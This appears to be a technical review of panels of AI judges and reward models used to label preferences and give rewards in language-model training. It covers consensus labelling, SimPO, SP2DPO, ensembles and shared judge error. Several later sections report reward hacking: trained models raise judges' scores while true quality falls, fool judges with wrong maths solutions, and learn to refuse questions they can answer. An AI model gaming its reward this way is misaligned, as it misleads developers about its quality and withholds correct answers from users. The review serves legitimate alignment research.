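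Qwen2 72B rated the quality gap within each pair from 0 to 10, and the average was 1.2 for Donkey and about 5.5 for samples from UltraFeedback. The small gaps on Donkey explain why judges agree much less there. On ordinary datasets, where one response is often plainly worse, different reward models agree on 80% to 90% of pairs. On Donkey, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with another reward model, ArmoRM, on 63% of pairs, with Qwen3 4B on 58% and with Gemma 3 4B on 53%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

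High agreement on ordinary pairs may also help explain why changing the judge made little difference in Tülu 3, which tested this on UltraFeedback prompts and responses. If two judges give the same label to most pairs, the models trained on their labels can't differ much.

Yin and Shi divided Donkey into two parts. The consensus set contains the pairs on which every judge prefers the same response, and the individual set contains the rest. The label for a pair in the individual set depends on which judge the researchers follow. Either choice would be reasonable in one such pair, in which the user asked for a safety review of construction plans but had not attached them. Skywork preferred a response with a framework and sample findings, while ArmoRM preferred one with a six-step checklist and a report outline.

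### How SimPO uses the labels

The trained model was Gemma 2 2B, and the training method was SimPO, a relative of DPO with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. SimPO differs from DPO in three ways. It scores a response by the probability the current model gives it, without comparing this to a frozen copy of the model. It divides by length, since a long response would otherwise score lower for having more tokens. And it sets a target $\gamma$ for how far the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's.

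Suppose that $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, and that the average log-probability per token is −0.9 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one. The scores are then −9 and −10. Their difference equals the target margin $\gamma$, so the input to $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is 0.69. In DPO, this loss would mean that the model has learned nothing from the pair yet, but in SimPO the model already favours the chosen response and training still pushes it to widen the lead.

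### Results at full size and at equal size

Yin and Shi tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks scored by an AI judge. Only the AlpacaEval 2 scores included a correction for length.

| Labels | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 37.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 10,000 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 46.4 |
| ArmoRM alone | 10,000 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 54.7 |
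| Skywork alone | 10,000 | 48.2 | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Consensus of the two | about 6,000 | 52.2 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| ArmoRM alone | about 6,000 | 49.8 | 54.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork alone | about 6,000 | 47.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| Consensus, with random labels on disputed pairs | 10,000 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 54.6 |
| Consensus, reversed | about 6,000 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

When the training sets were the same size, models trained on the consensus labels scored almost four points higher on average than models trained on either judge's labels. The lead disappeared when the judges' full datasets were used, and Skywork's 10,000 labels gave the highest average. None of the labels had much effect on knowledge and mathematics. The average over three such tests was 32.7 before training and between 33.3 and 33.7 after training on the consensus labels or either judge's full set.

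Random labels also raised the average by 3.8 points, more than a quarter of the gain from Skywork's full set. That part of the gain must come from training on GPT-4o's responses, regardless of which one is labelled as better.

The consensus lead on AlpacaEval 2 is also less certain than it looks. Qwen2 72B scored the answers for these results, but when Llama 3.1 70B scored them, Skywork's full set came first with 52.8, ahead of consensus with 51.4 and ArmoRM with 51.0. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about two points on each test.

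One of the four judges, used alone, did better than the consensus. Training on Gemma 3 4B's labels for all 10,000 pairs gave a score of 54.8 on AlpacaEval 2, so a developer who had tried each judge separately on that benchmark would have chosen Gemma over the panel. Gemma 3 4B is a small general model that agreed with Skywork hardly more often than chance. It belongs to the same family as the trained model, which may have helped. Yin and Shi don't give an Arena-Hard score for training on its labels alone.

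### What the second judge does

With two judges, the consensus labels are Skywork's labels on the pairs where ArmoRM agrees. ArmoRM only filters out pairs and never changes a label, so the experiment tests how pairs are selected more than how they are labelled.

A simple calculation shows why this selection could help at equal size but not at full size. Suppose that every pair has a correct label, that each judge is right on 76% of the pairs, and that the judges err independently:

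| Dataset | Right labels | Wrong labels | Surplus of right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 10,000 pairs | 7,600 | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| Consensus, 6,352 pairs | 5,776 | 576 | 5,200 |
| One judge, 6,352 pairs | 4,828 | 1,524 | 3,304 |

The judges agree on about 64% of pairs, close to the 63% in Donkey. When two judges disagree, exactly one is right, and if they are equally accurate, each is right on half of the disputed pairs. Removing those pairs from one judge's set then removes as many right labels as wrong ones, so the surplus of right labels over wrong ones is unchanged. If right and wrong labels roughly cancel in training, the consensus set should do about as well as one judge's full set and better than a smaller set from one judge. The results in Donkey fit this pattern, with the consensus average of 55.9 falling between the two judges' full-set averages.

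On this account, consensus saves training time but not labelling effort. Yin and Shi needed 10,000 pairs of responses and 20,000 judgments to get about 6,300 consensus pairs. They didn't try using one judge to label 20,000 pairs, which would have taken the same number of judgments. Skywork's average still rose by about four points between 6,000 and 10,000 pairs.

Adding more judges made the trade-off worse. Requiring a third judge to agree left 4,000 pairs and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 52.2 to 50.8. Requiring a fourth left 3,000 pairs and lowered the score to 46.7. Yin and Shi attribute the drop to the shortage of data, which fits their finding that Skywork's labels alone gave 39.9 with 2,000 pairs and 47.2 with 6,000. Since 3,000 pairs from the strictest consensus nearly matched 6,000 from Skywork, the consensus labels probably still improved the model more per pair than a single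 judge's labels did.

A single judge might make a similar selection by keeping the pairs with the largest difference between its two scores. Yin and Shi say they used each reward model's rankings to cut its dataset to 6,000 pairs, which could mean they kept the clearest pairs or took a random sample. If they kept the clearest pairs, ArmoRM's agreement adds something that Skywork's scores can't provide. If they took a random sample, a filter based on one judge might do as well as the panel.

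### Labels on the disputed pairs

The runs with 10,000 pairs allow a cleaner comparison because Skywork's and ArmoRM's full sets contain the same prompts and responses. The labels also match, except on about 3,700 pairs where the two judges chose opposite responses.

The average was 54.6 with random labels on those pairs, 54.7 with ArmoRM's labels and 56.4 with Skywork's. Yin and Shi conclude that individual preferences carry a real but weak signal. Only Skywork's results on Arena-Hard support this. Its labels raised the score there from 58.0 to 64.6 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.2 to 48.2.

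Length is a likely reason for the split. Answers were 34% longer than the original model's after training on Skywork's labels, 17% longer after training on the consensus labels, and 10% shorter after training on ArmoRM's. Skywork seems to favour longer responses when two answers are otherwise close, and Arena-Hard, as used here, doesn't correct for length. The consensus set leaves out pairs on which the two judges' length preferences conflict, which reduces the influence of each judge's preference.

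That would help if a preference for long answers is a bias, but it would lose coverage if some users want detail and others want brevity. Either way, the method removes the pairs on which the judges disagree. A more varied panel would agree on fewer pairs, and the pairs it removed would include many on which people also disagree.

### Do people find the agreed pairs clearer?

A small human study supports the view that consensus selects clear pairs. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, three language models compared candidate corrections, and the researchers kept only unanimous labels for training. Four people then judged 50 of the unanimous pairs and 50 on which the models had split two to one.

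The people reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and 38% of the split ones, a statistically significant difference. When they did, their choice matched the models' label on 77% of the unanimous pairs and 58% of the split ones. This second comparison covers only 31 unanimous and 19 split pairs, so chance could explain the difference. So the evidence that unanimous pairs are clearer is stronger than the evidence that their labels are more accurate.

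In this study, people judged the labels, not a trained model's answers. In the experiments that trained models on consensus labels, AI judges scored the chat tests.

### Single judges that already combine sources

Strictly speaking, each of Yin and Shi's reward models combines several sources of preferences. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), ArmoRM learned from ten preference datasets. Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from data that several language models labelled with human guidance. Because each judge has already averaged over many labellers, comparing one reward model with two may understate what a panel adds to a judge trained on preferences from fewer sources. The comparison also doesn't show how a panel of ordinary language models would perform.

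### A panel of language models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS*, tested a panel of AI judges. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate good answers, then had it write five responses to each of 6,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Three larger models wrote assessments of every pair of responses, and one of the three, Qwen2 72B, then read the assessments and gave a final verdict. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders, marked the best of the five responses as chosen and the worst as rejected, and trained Llama on these choices with DPO.

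They repeated this with other judges in place of the panel. Every version started from the same model and used the same method to produce five candidate responses per prompt.

| Judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 43.8 | 8.33 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.4 | 8.36 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 55.8 | 8.31 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 56.8 | 8.31 | 48.8 |
| Panel of these three | 57.2 | 8.58 | 48.3 |
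| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 8.76 | 44.1 |
| ArmoRM | 57.8 | 8.56 | 42.3 |

The panel beat its average member by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard. Compared with Gemma, its best member on both tests, it scored 0.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.5 lower on Arena-Hard. It clearly beat all three members only on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o did better than the panel.

As in Kohli's MNLI test, the panel mainly protects against choosing a poor judge. Llama had the highest RewardBench score at 84.0, followed by Qwen2 at 83.2 and Gemma at 80.9, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have picked Llama and lost more than three points on Arena-Hard.

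That protection requires four times as many model calls. With ten comparisons per prompt, each judged in two orders, a single judge makes 120,000 judgments. The panel needed four calls for each judgment, or 480,000 in total. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best combination of models, which may have favoured the panel. Since the last model reads the others' reasoning before deciding, some of the gain could come from a second round of reasoning rather than from different points of view. A fair control would have Qwen2 72B write three assessments itself and then give the verdict.

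### Three rubrics for one model

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, report a larger gain from agreement, but their judges are three copies of Qwen3 8B, one instructed to score helpfulness, one factual accuracy and one conciseness. Mistral 7B wrote about 54,000 responses, and the researchers kept only those that all three copies scored high or all three scored low. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 points from the scores. This left 1,871 responses, or 3.4%, for training with KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

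Averaged over four seeds, the trained model scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.18 when the researchers selected the same number of responses by helpfulness score alone. Most of this lead depends on the fourth copy. When the researchers used agreement among only the other three, the model scored 7.24, which differs from 7.18 by no more than the variation between seeds and is below Mistral's 7.41 before training. In a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model scored 7.80, slightly below the original model's 7.85.

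Yao and colleagues also replaced Qwen3 8B as the judge with Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini. Between 71% and 75% of the selected responses stayed the same, and the MT-Bench scores were 7.45 and 7.46. The choice of model behind the three rubrics hardly mattered, which supports those who prefer one good judge.

### SP2DPO: a panel that sets weights

A panel can also adjust how much each pair counts, without removing any pairs. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, kept the original labels on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs and asked Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash two questions about each pair. How large is the difference between the responses, and how confident is the model that the label is justified? Both answers are numbers from 0 to 1, written $m$ and $c$ here. They set a separate $\beta$ for each pair in the DPO loss:

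$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\, m_i c_i$$

Each of the three models answered three differently worded prompts. For each model, the method takes the median of $m \times c$ over the prompts and converts it to a $\beta$. It then averages the three $\beta$ values.

In one pair, the user asks where to find a turkey vulture to ride. The chosen response warns against it and the rejected one suggests places to look. The panel's $\beta$ for this pair is 0.257. In another, the user asks for a picture of a dog, and both responses explain that they can't show one. The $\beta$ for that pair is 0.059.

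Each pair changes the model with strength $\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between $\log\rho(y_w)$ and $\log\rho(y_l)$ from the DPO loss. At the start $\Delta$ is zero, so the vulture pair has more than four times as much effect as the dog pair. The effect of a pair with a high $\beta$ fades sooner as $\Delta$ grows, and when $\Delta$ reaches 10 on both pairs, the dog pair has slightly more effect. The paper proves that no fixed set of weights on the ordinary loss, such as counting some pairs several times, can reproduce the effect of a separate $\beta$ for each pair.

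The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the three models on which the researchers ran the full panel.

| How $\beta$ is set | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.8 | 39.0 | 30.7 |
| One value for all pairs, best of three tried | 7.5 | 41.1 | 34.8 |
| Random value for each pair | 6.0 | 39.4 | 32.0 |
| One annotator, three prompts | 7.0 | 40.9 to 41.6 | 32.4 to 33.6 |
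| Three annotators, three prompts | 6.8 | 41.0 | 34.2 |

The panel's values beat random ones on all three models, so the annotations contain useful information. But Llama was the only model on which the panel did better than a single annotator with the same three prompts, and the panel did not beat ordinary DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$ on any model. That baseline has a small advantage, because the researchers picked its $\beta$ using the same test.

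He and colleagues also ran eight versions of the panel with only one prompt wording. Averaging over the three annotators beat the typical single annotator in five of the eight and the best single annotator in one. The researchers present the panel as a stable default that doesn't always give the highest score.

SP2DPO lacks one possible benefit of a panel, which is the ability to reverse a label. It can only weaken labels that the annotators doubt, so GPT-4's original labels still determine the direction of training on every pair.

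### A pilot that favoured disagreement

Consensus methods are based on the assumption that disputed items are less useful for training. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab tested nearly the opposite assumption by choosing the prompts on which the judges disagreed most. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with DPO for three rounds, once on those prompts and once on the same number of random prompts. The labels came from the panel's average score in both cases, so the pilot compares ways of choosing prompts and doesn't test a panel against a single judge.

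A judge not used for labelling then scored the models' answers to 120 prompts. Across three seeds, choosing disputed prompts raised the score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The mean increase was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to +0.069, so the result is compatible with a useful gain, no effect or a loss.

Three seeds were too few for the difference to reach statistical significance. The researchers' exact test calculates how often a difference at least this large would appear if the sign of each seed's result were random. Three seeds allow eight combinations of signs, and two of them are always at least as extreme as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

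## What happens when a model is optimised against a panel

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test judges on a fixed set of responses, but the responses change during training. Any method that rewards high scores makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score well only because of the judge's errors. Researchers call this reward hacking. They use the term over-optimisation when the judge's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

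Selecting the response that a judge scores highest tends to favour responses the judge overrates, even if the judge's accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a judge's score is a response's quality plus an error, and both are normally distributed across responses with a standard deviation of 1. For a response picked at random, the average error is zero. If a developer samples 32 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will average 2.9 points above the mean, and half of that excess is error.

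A panel makes such responses harder to find, provided that its judges don't all overrate the same ones.

### Early experiments with several reward models

The first experiments used panels of reward models, known as ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed a design by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold model labels the pairs of responses used to train smaller reward models, then grades the responses that score best with the smaller models. Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

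They first sampled up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one the panel scored highest. With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, the gold score never fell as the number of samples grew. The plain average also prevented a fall, except when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency. The panels' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when the labels were noisy.

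In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation. They stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Stopping it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained the same type of language model five times, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out preference pairs, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, so similar accuracy on fixed pairs did not mean they would steer a model the same way.

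Panels worked better when their members differed before fine-tuning. In one test on summaries, responses picked by a single reward model beat the starting model's responses 85.3% of the time on average. Responses picked by a panel won 87.3% of the time when its members shared their pretraining, and 90% when they did not. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the responses, so all three figures may be too high.

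Some errors persisted with every panel. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction as the trained model moves away from the data they learned from.

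Those reward models shared a design and their preference data, so judges from different developers might do better. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics. It trained Qwen3 4B using four models' average confidence that its solutions were right as the reward. The four models came from different developers, and one was the model being trained. Accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the panel's score kept rising. The judges were small base models, and stronger ones might have delayed the decline.

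Wrong answers that mislead one judge can also mislead others. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics using feedback from judges that had no answer key. The judges passed more and more solutions while accuracy stayed flat, and the wrong solutions also misled judges from other model families.

### Shared and judge-specific error

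Afrin and Shihab give a mathematical account of why panels help only up to a point. Write judge $j$'s score for response $y$ as

$$R_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_j(y)$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is an error specific to judge $j$. Suppose that these errors are independent, that each judge's total error has a variance of $s^2$, and that a fraction $r$ of this variance comes from the shared part. Then $r$ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. Averaging $J$ judges divides the variance of the specific part by $J$ and leaves the shared part as it was:

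$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{J}$$

This is the variance behind the effective number of votes, to which Afrin and Shihab add the effect of search. If a developer samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, the expected amount by which that score overstates the response's quality is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\,\ln K}$$

The bound leaves out any constant error that applies to every response to a prompt, since that can't change which response wins. It also assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.6, the bounds are:

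| Judges | Variance of the average error | Bound, best of 32 | Bound, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00\,s^2$ | $2.63\,s$ | $3.72\,s$ |
| 2 | $0.80\,s^2$ | $2.35\,s$ | $3.33\,s$ |
| 4 | $0.70\,s^2$ | $2.20\,s$ | $3.12\,s$ |
| 16 | $0.63\,s^2$ | $2.08\,s$ | $2.94\,s$ |
| Unlimited | $0.60\,s^2$ | $2.04\,s$ | $2.88\,s$ |

Using four judges instead of one lowers the bound for the best of 32 responses from 2.63 to 2.20, and no number of judges can lower it below 2.04. If the judges' errors were unrelated, four judges would halve it to 1.32. Choosing from more responses can cancel the gain. The bound is the same for four judges and 141 responses as for one judge and 32 responses, and it is higher for an unlimited panel and 1,024 responses.

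These figures are upper limits. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The search is also much narrower when a developer only labels existing responses. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which lowers the factor for one judge from 2.63 to 1.67. Shared errors are a greater danger in reinforcement learning, where the judges keep scoring new responses from a model being trained to raise their scores. The bound applies there only if the errors stay within the assumed limits as the model changes.

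Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse training itself. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best possible model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If every judge overrates a certain style by one point, training multiplies the odds of that style by an extra 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by 148 when $\beta = 0.2$. They prove that as a panel grows, the quality of the resulting model approaches that of a model trained on the judges' expected score. Averaging therefore removes errors that differ between judges, but the model still learns any error left in the average. The proof assumes that each judge is drawn independently from the same population, and the researchers didn't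 test panels experimentally.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

It might seem that a panel could at least warn a developer when its scores are unreliable. But the expected variance among the judges' scores for a response is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

and the shared error $c$ doesn't appear in it. Take two panels of four judges in which every judge has an error variance of 1. If a tenth of the variance is shared, the disagreement is 0.675 and the average score has an error variance of 0.325. If nine-tenths is shared, the disagreement drops to 0.075 and the error variance rises to 0.925. The panel that looks more reliable is much worse.

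No calculation on the scores alone can correct an error that every judge shares. Suppose every judge gives a long answer 8 points and a short one 6. The long answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and every judge may add two points for length. The scores are the same either way. Penalising disagreement, as Coste and colleagues did, or keeping only consensus labels therefore protects only against errors specific to individual judges.

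### An audit with five judges

Afrin and Shihab also measured how much a real panel helps. A very small model, SmolLM2 360M, wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. The researchers tested all 31 possible panels, from single judges to all five, and compared six ways of using the scores. They kept 120 problems for the final test, in which they counted a solution as right if its answer exactly matched the known one.

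| Way of choosing one of the 32 solutions | Problems solved, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| CARE, which models shared biases | 11 |
| Average of five judges | 12 |
| Lowest score, disagreement penalty or weights based on the judges' errors | 13 each |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

The full panel's average picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced how much the winning solution was overrated. None of the more elaborate methods solved significantly more problems than the plain average. All of them failed to pick a correct solution for most of the problems that had one, though the task was unusually hard because only about 3% of the solutions were correct.

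An earlier audit also found that adding reward models reduced overstated scores more than it improved the choice of responses. Going from one reward model to four reduced overstatement by 33% for one response-writing model and 46% for another, but reduced the quality lost through bad choices by only 10% and 16%. The audit tested only one panel of four, so part of the change may come from which reward models were added. It also measured quality with another reward model.

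### Twelve rejected answers

A judge's errors can also affect a model's answers to questions the judge never scored. Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) studied what trained models carry over to new questions. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, they taught Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point. The graders included the answer key, five open judges from different developers, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers chose.

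By default, the open judges accepted most answers, including many wrong ones, so some models learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the confidence a judge needed to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, and the Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right.

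One dataset's 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly. The strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of questions about 187 other former-state capitals that it had previously got right, but to only 1% of questions about the capitals of present-day states. The information was still in the model, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

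Yue and Vance checked that these few verdicts were the cause by building a grader that copied the Mistral judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. The table gives the share of known capitals of former states that the models refused to name after training.

| Correct training answers rejected | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
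| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| All 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test on Llama with a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key. Rejecting the twelve raised refusals to name the capitals of former states from 5% to 90%. On ordinary test questions, Llama said "I don't know" 8% of the time when the grader accepted the twelve and 6% when it rejected them, so the overall rate did not show that a category had disappeared.

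### Why a majority of five judges didn't help

Yue and Vance then trained models on the majority verdict of the five open judges, with thresholds set so that the panel also accepted 35% of answers. The panel was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected eleven of the twelve former-state answers from Qwen and ten of the twelve from Llama. After training, Qwen refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama 95%. When four of the judges were each used alone, Qwen refused 53% to 82% and Llama 89% to 98%.

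The vote failed because the judges rejected the same right answers. Among four judges compared on this dataset, when one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 17% to 29% when the first judge accepted it. Uncertainty in the trained model doesn't explain the pattern, because the judges also rejected more than a third of the right answers that the model had given in all 32 of its samples.

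Strict grading causes part of the loss. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any grader that accepts only 35% must reject more than half of the right ones. But when the researchers rejected right answers at random until models said "I don't know" as often as those trained by single judges, Llama refused only 50% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen 19%. Random rejections also gave the models no incentive to refuse one kind of question more than another.

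The researchers computed the panel's verdicts once, before training, and kept them fixed, as a developer does with preference labels. The loss therefore came from a pattern already in the labels, because the models could not search for new answers that would mislead the judges.

Mistakes peculiar to one judge did much less damage on new questions. When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the model often memorised that answer for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to other questions. The figure was 26% when the comparison included mistakes that the judges shared. A panel is best at removing mistakes peculiar to one judge, which were also the ones that spread least.

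A more lenient panel might have done better. Yue and Vance loosened the panel until it accepted as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges did. It then rejected two of Qwen's twelve former-state answers and four of Llama's, while the single judges rejected between four and eight. They didn't train a model on those verdicts, but in their other runs, judges that rejected no more than two of the twelve removed at most 12% of the category, while judges that rejected four to six removed between 5% and 65%. It may therefore be better to use a panel's extra accuracy to accept more right answers than to make the panel stricter.

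These results cover only short factual answers and models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers found a second lost category, questions about which country a place is in, but it came from the same dataset. In one attempt at a different task, deciding when to refuse requests, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it remains unknown whether preferences in open-ended chat spread in the same way.

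### When only an outside check helps

A panel helps against errors that its members don't share, especially if the search is limited, but correcting shared errors requires information from outside the panel. In Yue and Vance's experiments, models trained with the answer key, with Sonnet, or with a judge that could see the correct answer refused at most 2% of the questions about former-state capitals, but these graders were also less strict. When the judge that could see the correct answer was made to accept only 35% of responses, many of the refusals returned.

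The outside information can come from the untrained model instead of a better judge. Yue and Vance also sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it. On a 100-point scale, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and they refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did worse for Qwen on one dataset, where the model was often confidently wrong. Checking for this problem requires some labelled questions.

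A similar comparison can reveal a shared error before training. When the untrained model gave the same answer in at least 31 of 32 samples, the strict judges rejected 75% of the answers about former states, compared with 46% of answers on all subjects for one model and 39% for the other. A developer who sorted the rejections by subject would have seen the problem.

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, and a model's most frequent answer isn't necessarily the one people like best, so developers often use another AI judge as an outside check. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family graded the model's responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps, alongside the judge used for training. A constant bias in either judge only shifts its scores up or down, so the warning sign is a widening gap between the two judges' scores. But if both judges reward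 the same fault, both scores can rise as the fault gets worse.

The same uncertainty affects evidence that a better single judge can prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that trained models eventually received almost the highest possible score from their own judge, whether or not that judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Evaluation by a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, showed severe reward hacking when the training judge did not reason first, but rising quality when it did. This is encouraging for advocates of one good judge, but the evidence of improvement again depends on one AI model's evaluation.

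An outside judge should at least have learned from different data. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more reward hacking when they graded their models with PaLM 2, which hadn't been trained on the preference data, than with the larger reward model that had. One outside judge may still not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible outside checks. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they tended to favour different responses where there was no answer key. On prompts like these, a developer would need people to rate the trained model's new responses.
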